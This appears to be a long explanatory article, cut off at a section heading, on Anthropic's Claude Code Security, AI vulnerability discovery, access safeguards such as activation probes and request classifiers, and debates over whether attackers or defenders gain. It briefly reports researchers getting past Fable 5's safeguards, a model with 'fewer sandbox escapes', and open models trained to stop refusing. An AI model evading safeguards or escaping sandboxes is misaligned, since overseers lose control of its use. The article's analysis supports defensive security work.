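# Claude Code Security: what AI vulnerability discovery means for attackers, defenders and open-source maintainers

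## What Anthropic launched and how it finds flaws

Claude Code Security searches a program's source code for security flaws and suggests fixes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, launched it for business customers on 20 February 2026 and invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for free, expedited access. Fifteen days earlier, the company's researchers had reported that their newest model had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source code, some of them decades old. People argued for the rest of the year about who gains when such flaws become easy to find.

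A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that someone can use to do what the software should not allow, such as reading another person's data. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. Defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw, so the ability to find it is *dual use*, meaning that it helps both of them.

### Open-source code and the path of a flaw

Open-source software has published source code that anyone may use, change and share. Each project has one or more *maintainers*, who decide what goes into it and when to release a new version. Some are paid, but many are volunteers. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning from authors at the ACM, a society of computer scientists, that many projects lack reliable funding for upkeep.

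Commercial software depends on this work. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a tool for moving data over networks that has many billions of installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) drew modern software as custom code on top of thirteen open-source components. Many such components are *libraries*, code that programmers build into their own programs instead of writing it themselves. A company whose app produces GIF images will normally ship a copy of a GIF library inside the app. If the library has a flaw, the app and every other product with a copy may well have it too. These products, and the organisations that run them, are *downstream* of the project.

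Repairing such a flaw takes several steps by different people. First, someone has to find it. Until the maintainers know about it, the flaw is a *zero-day*. A finder who wants it fixed will usually tell the maintainers privately and publish only after a fix is out or a set period, customarily 90 days, has passed. This is called *coordinated disclosure*. The maintainers then *triage* the report, which means checking whether the flaw is real and how serious it is, and deciding what to do first. Stenberg says this takes hours to days per report, and that the fix itself is usually quick once he has confirmed the problem. Next, the maintainers add the fix to the main branch, the copy of the code on which development continues, and later publish a release that contains it. Someone may also request a *CVE record*, an entry in the public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability an identifier,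 so that downstream organisations can check whether they have the flaw. Those organisations still have to test and install the new version.

A publicly known flaw is called an *N-day*, and it stays open on every system whose owner has not updated. The time between the release of a fix and its installation is the *patch gap*. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) attribute a large part of real-world harm to N-days. They consider N-days in some ways more dangerous than flaws that are not yet public, because attackers can use the patch to locate the flaw.

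A gap can also open earlier, between the fix and the release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviewed a researcher who looks for security fixes that are public on a project's main branch but not in a released version. Finding them used to be very hard, but Bressers says it is now "very easy to do".

### The February research

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The same day, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues on the company's Frontier Red Team published an account of what the model had found in open-source code. According to *Anthropic rolls out AI tool that can hunt software bugs* (Goldman, 2026), the team has about 15 researchers, who stress-test Anthropic's models and work out how people might misuse them. The team had spent more than a year on the cybersecurity side of this work, partly by entering Claude in hacking contests,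 with mixed results. According to VentureBeat, Claude solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest and placed sixth out of nine in another, where teams defended live networks against human attackers.

For the February work, the researchers put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects. They gave it standard utilities, Python, and the tools security researchers normally use, including debuggers, which let a user step through a program as it runs. They wanted to see what the model could do without specialized help, so they gave no instructions on using the tools and built no special software to guide the search. Because the results didn't depend on such software, other people can reproduce them with a model of similar strength.

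The search focused on memory corruption. One example is a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data. Some languages, such as C, do not prevent this. An overflow often crashes the program, and when it does not, a tool called an address sanitizer can catch it. A reported overflow is therefore fairly easy to test by running the program on the suspect input. A logic error leaves the program running normally while it does something it should not, such as showing one customer another customer's invoices, so confirming one requires knowing what the program was meant to do.

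Many crashes are harmless, so Carlini and colleagues did not accept a crash alone as evidence of a security flaw. They had Claude criticise its own results, discard duplicates and rank the rest. In the first round, their own security researchers then validated each finding and wrote the patches by hand. As the number of findings grew, the team brought in outside researchers to help. Axios reported in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* that an in-house or external researcher had checked every one of the more than 500 findings. The team said it checked them because language models sometimes invent bugs, which waste open-source developers' time.

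This method is fairly strong for what it can test, because a reproducible crash is hard to dispute. The "high-severity" label is less certain because Anthropic assigned it, and a maintainer who knows how people use the program may rate the same crash much lower. The count also covers only the type of flaw that is easiest to check, so it is weak evidence of how well the model finds logic errors.

### Rules, random inputs and reasoning

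Before language models, programmers had two main ways to automate this kind of search. Rule-based scanning, or static analysis, checks code for known bad patterns without running the program. It is good at catching exposed passwords or outdated encryption. GitHub's CodeQL, a more elaborate example, can trace whether input from an untrusted source reaches a dangerous function, but only within the limits of queries that somebody wrote beforehand. The second method, fuzzing, runs the program on enormous numbers of random inputs and records what breaks. It needs no list of patterns, but it tests only the parts of the program that its inputs reach. Fuzzers had run for years on some of the projects in Anthropic's test, using millions of hours of processor time.

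Claude had fuzzers too, and in two of the three cases that Carlini and colleagues chose to publish in detail, fuzzing got it nowhere.

Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF and PostScript files, was one of them. After fuzzing and a first reading of the code had both failed, the model searched the project's commit history, the record of changes to its code, and found an old change that added a missing size check before a function call. It then looked for other calls to the same function and found one, in a different file, that still lacked the check. Human researchers also use this technique, guessing why someone made a change and then looking for other places where the same reason applies.

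With OpenSC, which handles smart card data, the model again failed at first, then searched the code for functions that are often misused. It found code that joined several pieces of text in a row without checking that the result would fit in the memory set aside for it. Fuzzers had rarely reached that line because many conditions have to hold before it runs.

Of the three, OpenSC is the weakest evidence that reasoning works better than rules, because the function involved is notorious and rule-based scanners flag it all the time. In *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, a post to a security mailing list, Schwartz (2026) quoted a note in which the developer who replaced the function called it "a magnet to any static analysis tools and CVEs". Schwartz suspected that the maintainers thought the change pointless and were tired of reports. If the model added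 anything, it was the argument that this particular use of the function could really overflow.

CGIF, a library for writing GIF images, is a much better example. Its code assumed that compressed data is smaller than the original, which is almost always true. GIF compression builds a dictionary of sequences that have already appeared and replaces repeats with short codes. When the fixed-size dictionary fills up, the compressor has to insert a marker and start again. Claude saw that these markers could make the output larger than the input, so that it ran past the end of the memory reserved for it. Finding this flaw requires understanding the compression method. It would not be on any list of bad patterns, and Carlini and colleagues point out that even tests covering every line and branch of the library could miss it, because it appears only after a very specific sequence of operations.

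Merritt Baer, chief security officer of Enkrypt AI, a company that sells security for AI systems, described the change to VentureBeat as one "from pattern-matching to hypothesis generation". That description fits the Ghostscript and CGIF cases well. Others had shown this before Anthropic. According to VentureBeat, the researcher Sean Heelan had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model and no custom tools, and AISLE, a start-up that also uses AI to find flaws, had found all twelve vulnerabilities that the encryption library OpenSSL announced in January 2026.

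The three examples also show that a project can commit a fix before releasing it to users. Carlini and colleagues described all three flaws as patched. Malcolm (2026) checked on the day of the product launch, in *OpenSC, ghostscript, cgif issues from the recent Anthropic disclosure*, and found that all three projects had committed a fix but only CGIF had released one, in version 0.5.1. Ghostscript's latest release dated from September 2025, before the fix, and OpenSC's latest release also lacked its fix. He could find no CVE record for any of the three flaws. A company running the newest official version of Ghostscript that day still had the flaw, even though the fix was public and gave a good hint of where the flaw was.

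### The product and who could use it

Claude Code Security offered the same ability to customers through the web version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. According to Anthropic's *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026), the model first reads the code, works out how the parts interact and follows data through the program. It then tries to prove or disprove each result to weed out false alarms. The remaining results appear on a dashboard with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested patch. The tool includes the confidence rating because source code alone often doesn't settle whether a problem is real. Developers review the patches, and the tool applies none without their approval.

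Anthropic advertised the tool mainly for finding flaws in business logic and access control (the rules on who may see or do what), which rule-based scanners often miss. Its February research had set these logic errors aside because they are hard to confirm. When the tool scans a customer's code, there is no crash to confirm such a flaw, and the first check is the model's own review of its findings. VentureBeat asked Anthropic for the false-alarm rate before and after this review but published no figure.

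Anthropic called the launch a "limited research preview". Enterprise and Team customers could apply, as could open-source maintainers. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic rolls out embedded security scanning for Claude*, testers had to agree to use the tool only on code that their company owned and had the rights to scan, which ruled out other people's code and open-source projects. The condition was presumably meant to stop customers from looking for flaws in other people's software. But it seems inconsistent with the invitation to maintainers, because dozens or hundreds of contributors may hold the rights to an open-source project, and often there is no company at all.

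On 30 April 2026, after hundreds of organisations had tried the preview, Anthropic renamed Claude Code Security to Claude Security and opened it to all Enterprise customers as a public beta (Anthropic, *Claude Security is now in public beta*, 2026). In August the company added Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model for security work. Customers receive the model's findings but get no direct access to it (The Next Web, *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, 2026). Since October the tool has also rescanned code as it changes and marked findings as fixed when the patch lands (Pogorelec, *Claude Security can now spot vulnerabilities that reappear in code*, 2026). By Anthropic's count, thousands of organisations had by then used it to find more than a million vulnerabilities (KIberblick, *Claude Security prüft Repos jetzt im Dauerlauf*, 2026).

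In December 2026 Claude Security was still in beta. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists it for Enterprise plans only, and lists a separate plugin for other Claude Code users, which runs on the models they already have. Anthropic now has a different service for open-source projects, OSS Scanner, which it announced in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). According to the same announcement, language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of vulnerability finding, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

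### Four positions

People who accept these facts still disagree about what follows from them. Anthropic, which sells the tool, holds that defenders can get ahead if they receive such models early and *safeguards*, measures in or around a model that detect or block harmful use, hold attackers back. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, spoke to Axios of "a race between defenders and attackers". Josh Bressers, host of the Open Source Security podcast, thinks it is probably impossible to keep attackers out. He argues in *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* that they can go to plenty of other model providers. On this view, both sides benefit equally. The analyst Mitch Ashley is more concerned with what happens after discovery. In *Claude Found 500 Zero-Days. Who Patches Them Before Attackers Arrive?*, Ashley (2026) accuses vendors of "automating the wrong end of the problem", because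 fixing is the slow part. Snyk's *Claude Code Security* (2026) makes a similar argument, and Snyk sells products for finding and fixing flaws. Maintainers such as Stenberg speak as recipients of reports, which are easy to generate but hard to process, rarely come with a fix, and take up the time of people who may well be volunteers.

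## Anthropic's case that defenders can be put ahead

Anthropic says language models can now find serious flaws that people and older tools missed for years. Attackers will have such models too, but they can't use a flaw that has already been fixed. It argues that defenders should therefore get the models early and fix as much as they can before attackers catch up.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic predicted that attackers would use AI to find weaknesses faster than ever, and that defenders who moved quickly could find "those same weaknesses" and patch them. Logan Graham told Goldman that attackers were already using AI this way, and that a dual-use capability ought to give "defenders a leg up". He told Axios that the company wanted to "put the tools in the hands of defenders as fast as possible". Gabby Curtis, Anthropic's communications lead, told VentureBeat the aim was "tipping the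 scales towards defenders". Curtis added that the same reasoning could help an attacker exploit a flaw, "so we're being deliberate about how we release this". Both speak for the company that sells the tool, which is a good reason to examine their premises separately.

### The premises

The strongest part of Anthropic's case is its claim about what models can do. The February findings already supported it, and Carlini and colleagues thought models might soon exceed the speed and scale of expert human researchers. Josh Bressers, who disagrees with Anthropic about safeguards, wrote in *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* that they probably already had.

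Hardly anyone disputes that attackers will get such models, but the argument depends on their getting them later than defenders do. Carlini and colleagues wanted to secure as much code as possible "while the window exists" but did not estimate how long it would last. In June, Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would match its best security model within 6 to 12 months, and said they might release theirs without safeguards.

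The premise about patching is the weakest because it leaves out the patch gap. Attackers can learn from a patch, as Xiao and colleagues warn, so finding and fixing a flaw can temporarily increase the risk to anyone who updates slowly.

The phrase "those same weaknesses" also implies that attackers and defenders will find the same flaws. If a program contains thousands of flaws and each searcher finds a different few hundred, a defender can patch every flaw it finds and still leave an attacker with plenty to use. Early access helps most when both sides would have found the same flaws, or when defenders search so thoroughly that few are left. Anthropic seems to be counting on the second. Its *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes the aim as an advantage that "drives vulnerabilities ever closer to zero". That may be possible for one well-funded browser, but it is a much bigger ambition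 for all the software people run.

### The February safeguards

Giving defenders the capability first requires a way to hold attackers back. In February Anthropic had measures for this both in the product and around the model.

The product measures were the limited preview, the expedited access for maintainers and the rule that a developer must approve every patch. Maintainers presumably got priority because one fix in their code can protect many downstream products, and because, as Carlini and colleagues note, many projects have nobody who works on security. Unlike the other two measures, the approval rule protects projects from bad patches. It doesn't stop attackers, because they can exploit a flaw without needing a patch.

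Anthropic added *probes* to monitor the model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step to choose the next word. A probe measures these activations while the model is writing and detects patterns associated with a particular kind of misuse. Carlini and colleagues described new probes specifically for cybersecurity, which would help Anthropic's enforcement staff notice misuse and respond to it. Detection was the main defence in February, but they wrote that the company "may institute real-time intervention", including blocking traffic that it detects as malicious.

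The limited preview restricted access to Claude Code Security but not to the underlying model, Opus 4.6, which had been on general sale since 5 February. VentureBeat pointed out that anyone with access to Anthropic's API could use the same improvements. An attacker turned away from the preview could therefore pay to use the model and repeat the February search, with only Anthropic's probes and enforcement staff in the way. Curtis called the release "deliberate", which is fairly accurate for the packaged tool but much less so for the underlying capability.

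OpenAI made a different choice on the same day. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities* that the company rated its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, "high" for cybersecurity risk and delayed full API access. It limited more sensitive uses to security professionals it had vetted. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate attacks and was acting as a precaution.

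It was hard for outsiders to judge how well Anthropic's approach worked. VentureBeat asked the company about its false-alarm rate, how many reported flaws had a patch, how many were still in triage, and which safeguards distinguish attackers from defenders. Anthropic declined to describe its detection methods because it did not want to tip off attackers. That is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the lack of a patch count. VentureBeat published no figure for that either, though one would have helped readers judge whether defenders were getting ahead.

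Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic conceded that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work". Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. VentureBeat describes an experiment in which the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory had Claude attack a simulated water treatment plant. The laboratory's researchers estimated that Claude finished in three hours a job that normally takes weeks. This is a useful test when a plant's own engineers run it, but taking the same steps without permission is a crime.

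### Other providers and open models

Bressers doubted that Anthropic could limit access to the "good guys". He argued in *LLMs, 0-days, and maybe bears, oh my* that even if it did, everyone else could use another provider or an open model. He had just tried an open model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen for programmers, and found it "not bad".

Open-weight models are the harder half of this objection. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download the model, change it and run it on a private machine. The developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and users can usually train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The other half of the objection, about rival providers, is somewhat weaker than it was in February. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI, the largest rival provider, introduced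 its own restriction on 30 April, limiting its model GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders.

The best reply to Bressers is that attackers will get the capability, but it still matters when. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures the delay by testing open and closed models on 70 short security tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and on simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the networks, it got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. CAISI, a centre in the US Commerce Department that tests AI models, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. AISI calls the gap "preparation time" for defenders. It is shrinking. For most of 2025, AISI had measured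 a gap of 6 to 10 months.

If finders give maintainers the customary 90 days before publishing, a gap of four to seven months leaves one to four months for everyone downstream to install the fix. That is far more than a browser that updates itself needs, but it may be too little for a hospital or a power company. The reply is therefore good for some software and poor for the rest, and it gets weaker as the gap closes.

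The argument is also weak for Opus 4.6 itself. AISI measured how far open models trail closed ones, not how far attackers trail defenders. Anthropic had put Opus 4.6 on sale to everyone at once, so that lag gave defenders a head start only to the extent that the probes worked. To give defenders a real head start, Anthropic would have had to hold back the model, as it did with another model in April.

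### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described it as a general-purpose model that happened to be "strikingly capable" at computer security (*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic gave access to members of a new programme, described in *Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026). Eleven organisations joined Anthropic as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

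A year earlier, according to Anthropic, the best models could find flaws but could not reliably exploit them. Mythos Preview could do both. Working on its own, it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine. It also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. When writing exploits still took scarce human skill, releasing a powerful flaw-finder arguably helped defenders more than attackers, but a model that also writes the exploits removes much of that protection.

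Anthropic's argument rested on the same premises as in February, and it again warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". But it now controlled access much more strictly. In February it sold the model to everyone and watched for misuse, whereas under Glasswing it decided beforehand who could use the model. Vetting 50 organisations is far easier than judging millions of requests, so Glasswing answers Bressers's doubt about letting in only the good guys, at least for one model. His point about other providers and open models still stands.

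Giving only selected defenders access caused problems. At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that Anthropic later let them tell other companies, regulators, maintainers and the public, subject to the usual disclosure rules. By then, critics had complained for two months that 40 to 50 organisations could see flaws before everyone else. The new rules did not give anyone else the model, so a company outside the programme now depended on a partner choosing to warn it.

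Anthropic also earns money from selective access, a policy it defends as a public good, though this does not refute the safety argument. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations lobbying Anthropic for two months to get access, and notes that selective access lets the labs limit dangerous abilities to trusted users while charging for them. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products and compete with firms that had no access.

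### How access widened

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. By then the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was describing verification, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck. In the same announcement, it estimated that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. It could not yet offer them a model like Mythos because it had not built the strong, precise safeguards this required, and it knew of no other developer that had.

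One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, with much heavier safeguards. Smaller AI systems called *classifiers* check what users ask and what the model writes. When they detect a risky security request, they stop Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. These safeguards were strong but imprecise. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger than for any earlier model. Dianne Penn, who heads product management for Anthropic's research, told Axios that the safeguards would block some legitimate security work.

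Anthropic's post about these classifiers partly answers the question VentureBeat asked in February. It says that whether a use of the riskier techniques is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and "under what authorization". A classifier that sees only the request often can't determine either. Anthropic therefore chose to block penetration testing (a simulated attack with the owner's permission) and exploit writing for every Fable 5 user until it had better ways to limit them to people it could trust.

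Under the same post's rule for finding flaws, Fable 5 may find only those that other widely available models can also find. Withholding an ability that attackers can already get elsewhere hurts only defenders. The rule is close to Bressers's objection turned into policy, and it means the limit should move each time a rival or open model improves.

On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Anthropic, some US organisations got Mythos 5 back first, while it was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the two weeks were spent ensuring that Fable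 had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Foreign defenders, such as hospitals and banks, therefore depended on the US government as well as Anthropic for access. To end the dispute, Anthropic built an improved classifier, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

Meanwhile, open models kept improving. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% on the CyberGym test, ahead of Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, gave selected security partners access first, and has since published the weights. On the model's page, *GLM-5.3*, the developers write that the model's security skills "developed faster than we expected" and that it more than doubled its predecessor's results on tests of exploitation.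 CyberGym uses known flaws, so the score does not establish that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview. If the two are close, Glasswing's head start lasted less than five months, somewhat less than Anthropic forecast in June. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also attacked the policy itself, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools and that a few closed-model companies should not control them. Z.ai competes with those companies and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but many people without one would agree.

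Anthropic added Mythos 5 to Claude Security a week after that announcement, and began working with other security firms to build it into their products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers get only the findings because the risk is greatest when a malicious user can talk to the model directly and steer it. A customer who receives only a patch or an alert can't ask for an exploit. This is a sensible way to reach more people, but a list of unpatched flaws is still valuable to an attacker, so the safety of this approach depends heavily on making sure that customers scan only their own code.

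### The terms in December 2026

People who need to work with the model directly can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which reduces the blocking for users whose identity and work Anthropic has checked. It began in April with the Opus models. An early applicant, writing in AppSec Santa, described being blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon. Since 6 October the programme has had three levels and has included the Mythos models, and it now covers Mythos 5.2, which came out on 10 November according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*. The members of Project Glasswing are moving to the highest level. The current rules, from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), are these:

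| Level | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals, including maintainers | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
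| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | None |

An individual needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic keeps participants' data by default to check for misuse. These terms are less restrictive than in April, when a volunteer maintainer had little chance of using Mythos Preview except through one of the chosen organisations.

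The limits now apply mostly to offensive work. An independent researcher can use Claude to confirm that a flaw is real, but can't get approval for exploit development unless they belong to a qualifying organisation. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation has to show a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic warns that even approved users may still run into blocks on permitted tasks while it continues to adjust the classifiers.

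## The case that attackers and defenders gain alike

Rules about who may use a model matter only if access gives attackers or defenders an advantage. Several people who commented on the February launch doubted that it would, because they expected AI to speed up both sides and leave the balance between them much the same.

Oliver Sild, chief executive of Patchstack, argues that anyone who gives developers a tool like Claude Code Security also gives it to hackers, and that "the cat and mouse race" continues. *Anthropic brings 'frontier cybersecurity' to Claude Code as cyber stocks slide* (Sawers, 2026) quotes his reply to people who thought the tool would replace companies like his. Sild said Google and OpenAI had built similar systems earlier and kept them restricted "because they are all dual use". Patchstack sells website owners protection against software flaws, so he had a commercial reason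 to play down a new scanner.

Peter Dohr, a research intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set out the argument most fully in its *AI-Driven Code Analysis*. He argued that AI helps experts find weaknesses faster, which they can then patch or exploit. It also helps developers write and release more code, all of which defenders have to secure. Both sides respond by automating more of their work. Dohr concluded that such tools would leave the balance between them "fundamentally unaffected". The pace would increase, but neither side would gain a decisive advantage.

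Merritt Baer of Enkrypt AI told VentureBeat that offence and defence "are converging in capability" and that "the differentiator is oversight". She thinks an organisation that can't audit and limit how its staff use such a tool has added a new risk. Her company would benefit if customers agreed. The advice is sensible, but oversight mostly separates careful defenders from careless ones, because attackers don't have to audit anything.

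### Who else had the capability

Their shared premise, that Anthropic never had this ability to itself, has good evidence behind it.

In May 2025, nine months before the launch, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) described a Linux kernel flaw that Heelan had found with o3 through the ordinary API. The flaw was a *use-after-free* in the kernel's file-sharing server, meaning that the server releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. One connection could log off and release an object that another connection still needed, so finding the flaw meant working out how two connections interact.

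The model was far from reliable. According to Willison (2025), who quotes the post at length, Heelan first tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about, and it found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs. On a larger piece of code, it found the new flaw in 1 of 100 runs. Heelan put the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50. Anyone could buy access to o3, but users still had to choose the right code and recognise the one good report among dozens of bad ones. Heelan thought the model made experts more productive and was not about to replace them.

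AISLE's results in OpenSSL are stronger evidence, because the maintainers confirmed them. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE's researchers with all twelve flaws published on 27 January 2026, one of them jointly with a researcher from another company. OpenSSL rated one flaw high, one moderate and ten low. The flaw rated high was a buffer overflow. An attacker without a valid key could trigger it with a malformed message, and might then be able to run code on the machine. AISLE, which sells the system it used, started searching OpenSSL in August 2025, and OpenSSL adopted its fixes for five of the twelve flaws.

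All of this happened before Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, says the company combines several models and that its advantage lies in "the system, not the model" (Fort, in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*). If he is right, no single AI company can keep the capability from attackers by withholding a model, but attackers would need skill and time to build a comparable system. Opus 4.6 made this easier because it needed no special software and, as VentureBeat noted, was open to anyone with API access. Two days before Claude Code Security launched, Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) predicted that both attackers and defenders would use the capability.

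Later tests differ on how much a weaker model can do. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tried ten cheap models, five of them open-weight, on real flaws that AI systems had already found. Together they found most of the flaws again, although no single run did. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three public models the exact files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. The Mythos flaws may be harder to find, but the amount of searching also matters a great deal. In *HoF-Bench*, repeated scanning was the most consistent way to find more flaws, and switching between models helped further.

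Skilled users can also make up for a weaker model. At the Black Hat conference in August, Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University described a search of the Linux kernel with older GPT models. According to WeLiveSecurity, his team compared its results with the 479 kernel flaws attributed to Mythos. It found about 300 at first, about 600 after adding a better workflow, and about 1,000 after training the models on the properties of known flaws. The team couldn't report flaws as fast as it found them, so maintainers had not confirmed most of them when he spoke. Even if many are false alarms, Sild's premise that attackers can get this capability looks right, though they may sometimes get it a few months late.

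### From equal access to equal gain

The *offence-defence balance* compares how much each side must invest to win. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces its use in cybersecurity to Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, who asked in 2019 what happens when both sides invest more. Attackers and defenders may not gain equally from the same tool, because the same saving can help one side more.

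Dohr is right that faster discovery does not automatically favour defence, but that doesn't mean attackers and defenders gain equally. The extra code he describes burdens only defenders, so unless something offsets it, his premises imply that attackers gain more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a possible offset from Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products to defend, but also to help defenders design less vulnerable ones.

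Attackers and defenders may find different flaws, so the doubt about Anthropic's phrase "those same weaknesses" applies here too. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, raised this doubt long before language models could find flaws. In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?* (Schneier on Security, 2014), he asked whether the US government should report the flaws it finds or keep them as weapons, and answered that fixing them helps much more if flaws are scarce.

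*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies this to AI. An attacker's stock of zero-days consists of the flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has not, so the stock shrinks as their searches overlap more.

Suppose a program has ten flaws, and an attacker and a defender always find equal numbers of them. The defender publishes a fix for every flaw it finds, and the attacker learns about the flaw from the fix. The attacker can therefore use any flaw the defender missed, and any flaw whose fix users have not yet installed. The numbers here and below are illustrative.

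| Flaws each side finds | Found by both | Usable by the attacker if users install every fix in time | Usable if users install half the fixes in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 0 | 4 |

The top row can represent the situation before AI. If AI doubles what each side finds to four flaws and they still find different ones, the attacker has twice as many to use. If they find the same four, the defender gains, even if users update slowly. If each side finds eight, they must share at least six, because there are only ten flaws in total. Prompt updating leaves the attacker with two flaws or none, but slow updating leaves it with more than it had at the start. Dohr's prediction of no change holds in only one case, where each side finds eight, they share six, and everyone updates promptly.

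Slow updating can also make the defender's search counterproductive. In the second row, an attacker working alone would have four usable flaws, but the attacker has six when a defender publishes fixes that half the users ignore.

Under the same rules, suppose the two searches are independent and each side finds a share *p* of *N* flaws. The attacker finds *Np* flaws and the defender misses a share 1 − *p* of those, so if users update promptly, the attacker keeps *Np*(1 − *p*) on average. With ten flaws, the attacker keeps 1.6 when each side finds 20%, 2.5 at 50%, 1.6 at 80% and 0.9 at 90%. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker until both sides find half the flaws, and helps the defender after that.

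If users install only a share *f* of the fixes in time, the attacker can also use *Np*(1 − *f*) flaws revealed by published fixes. If users install half, the turning point moves from 50% to 75%, and the attacker can still use five flaws when both sides find all ten.

More elaborate models also show that the balance can shift when attackers and defenders speed up equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) treats flaws as a queue that defenders work through while attackers' activity on the open ones grows. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if that growth is slower than both the rate at which defenders find flaws and the rate at which they patch them. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up attack and defence in the same proportion. Patching keeps up but discovery doesn't, so the expected number of exploits grows without bound. In an earlier queue model, *A Queueing-Theoretic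 Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI quadrupled the arrival of flaws and the rate of attack while defenders' resources stayed the same, and the number of open flaws rose substantially. The inputs in both papers are assumptions, as they are in the ten-flaw example, so the models show that equal acceleration can shift the balance, but not which way it has shifted.

### Whether both sides find the same flaws

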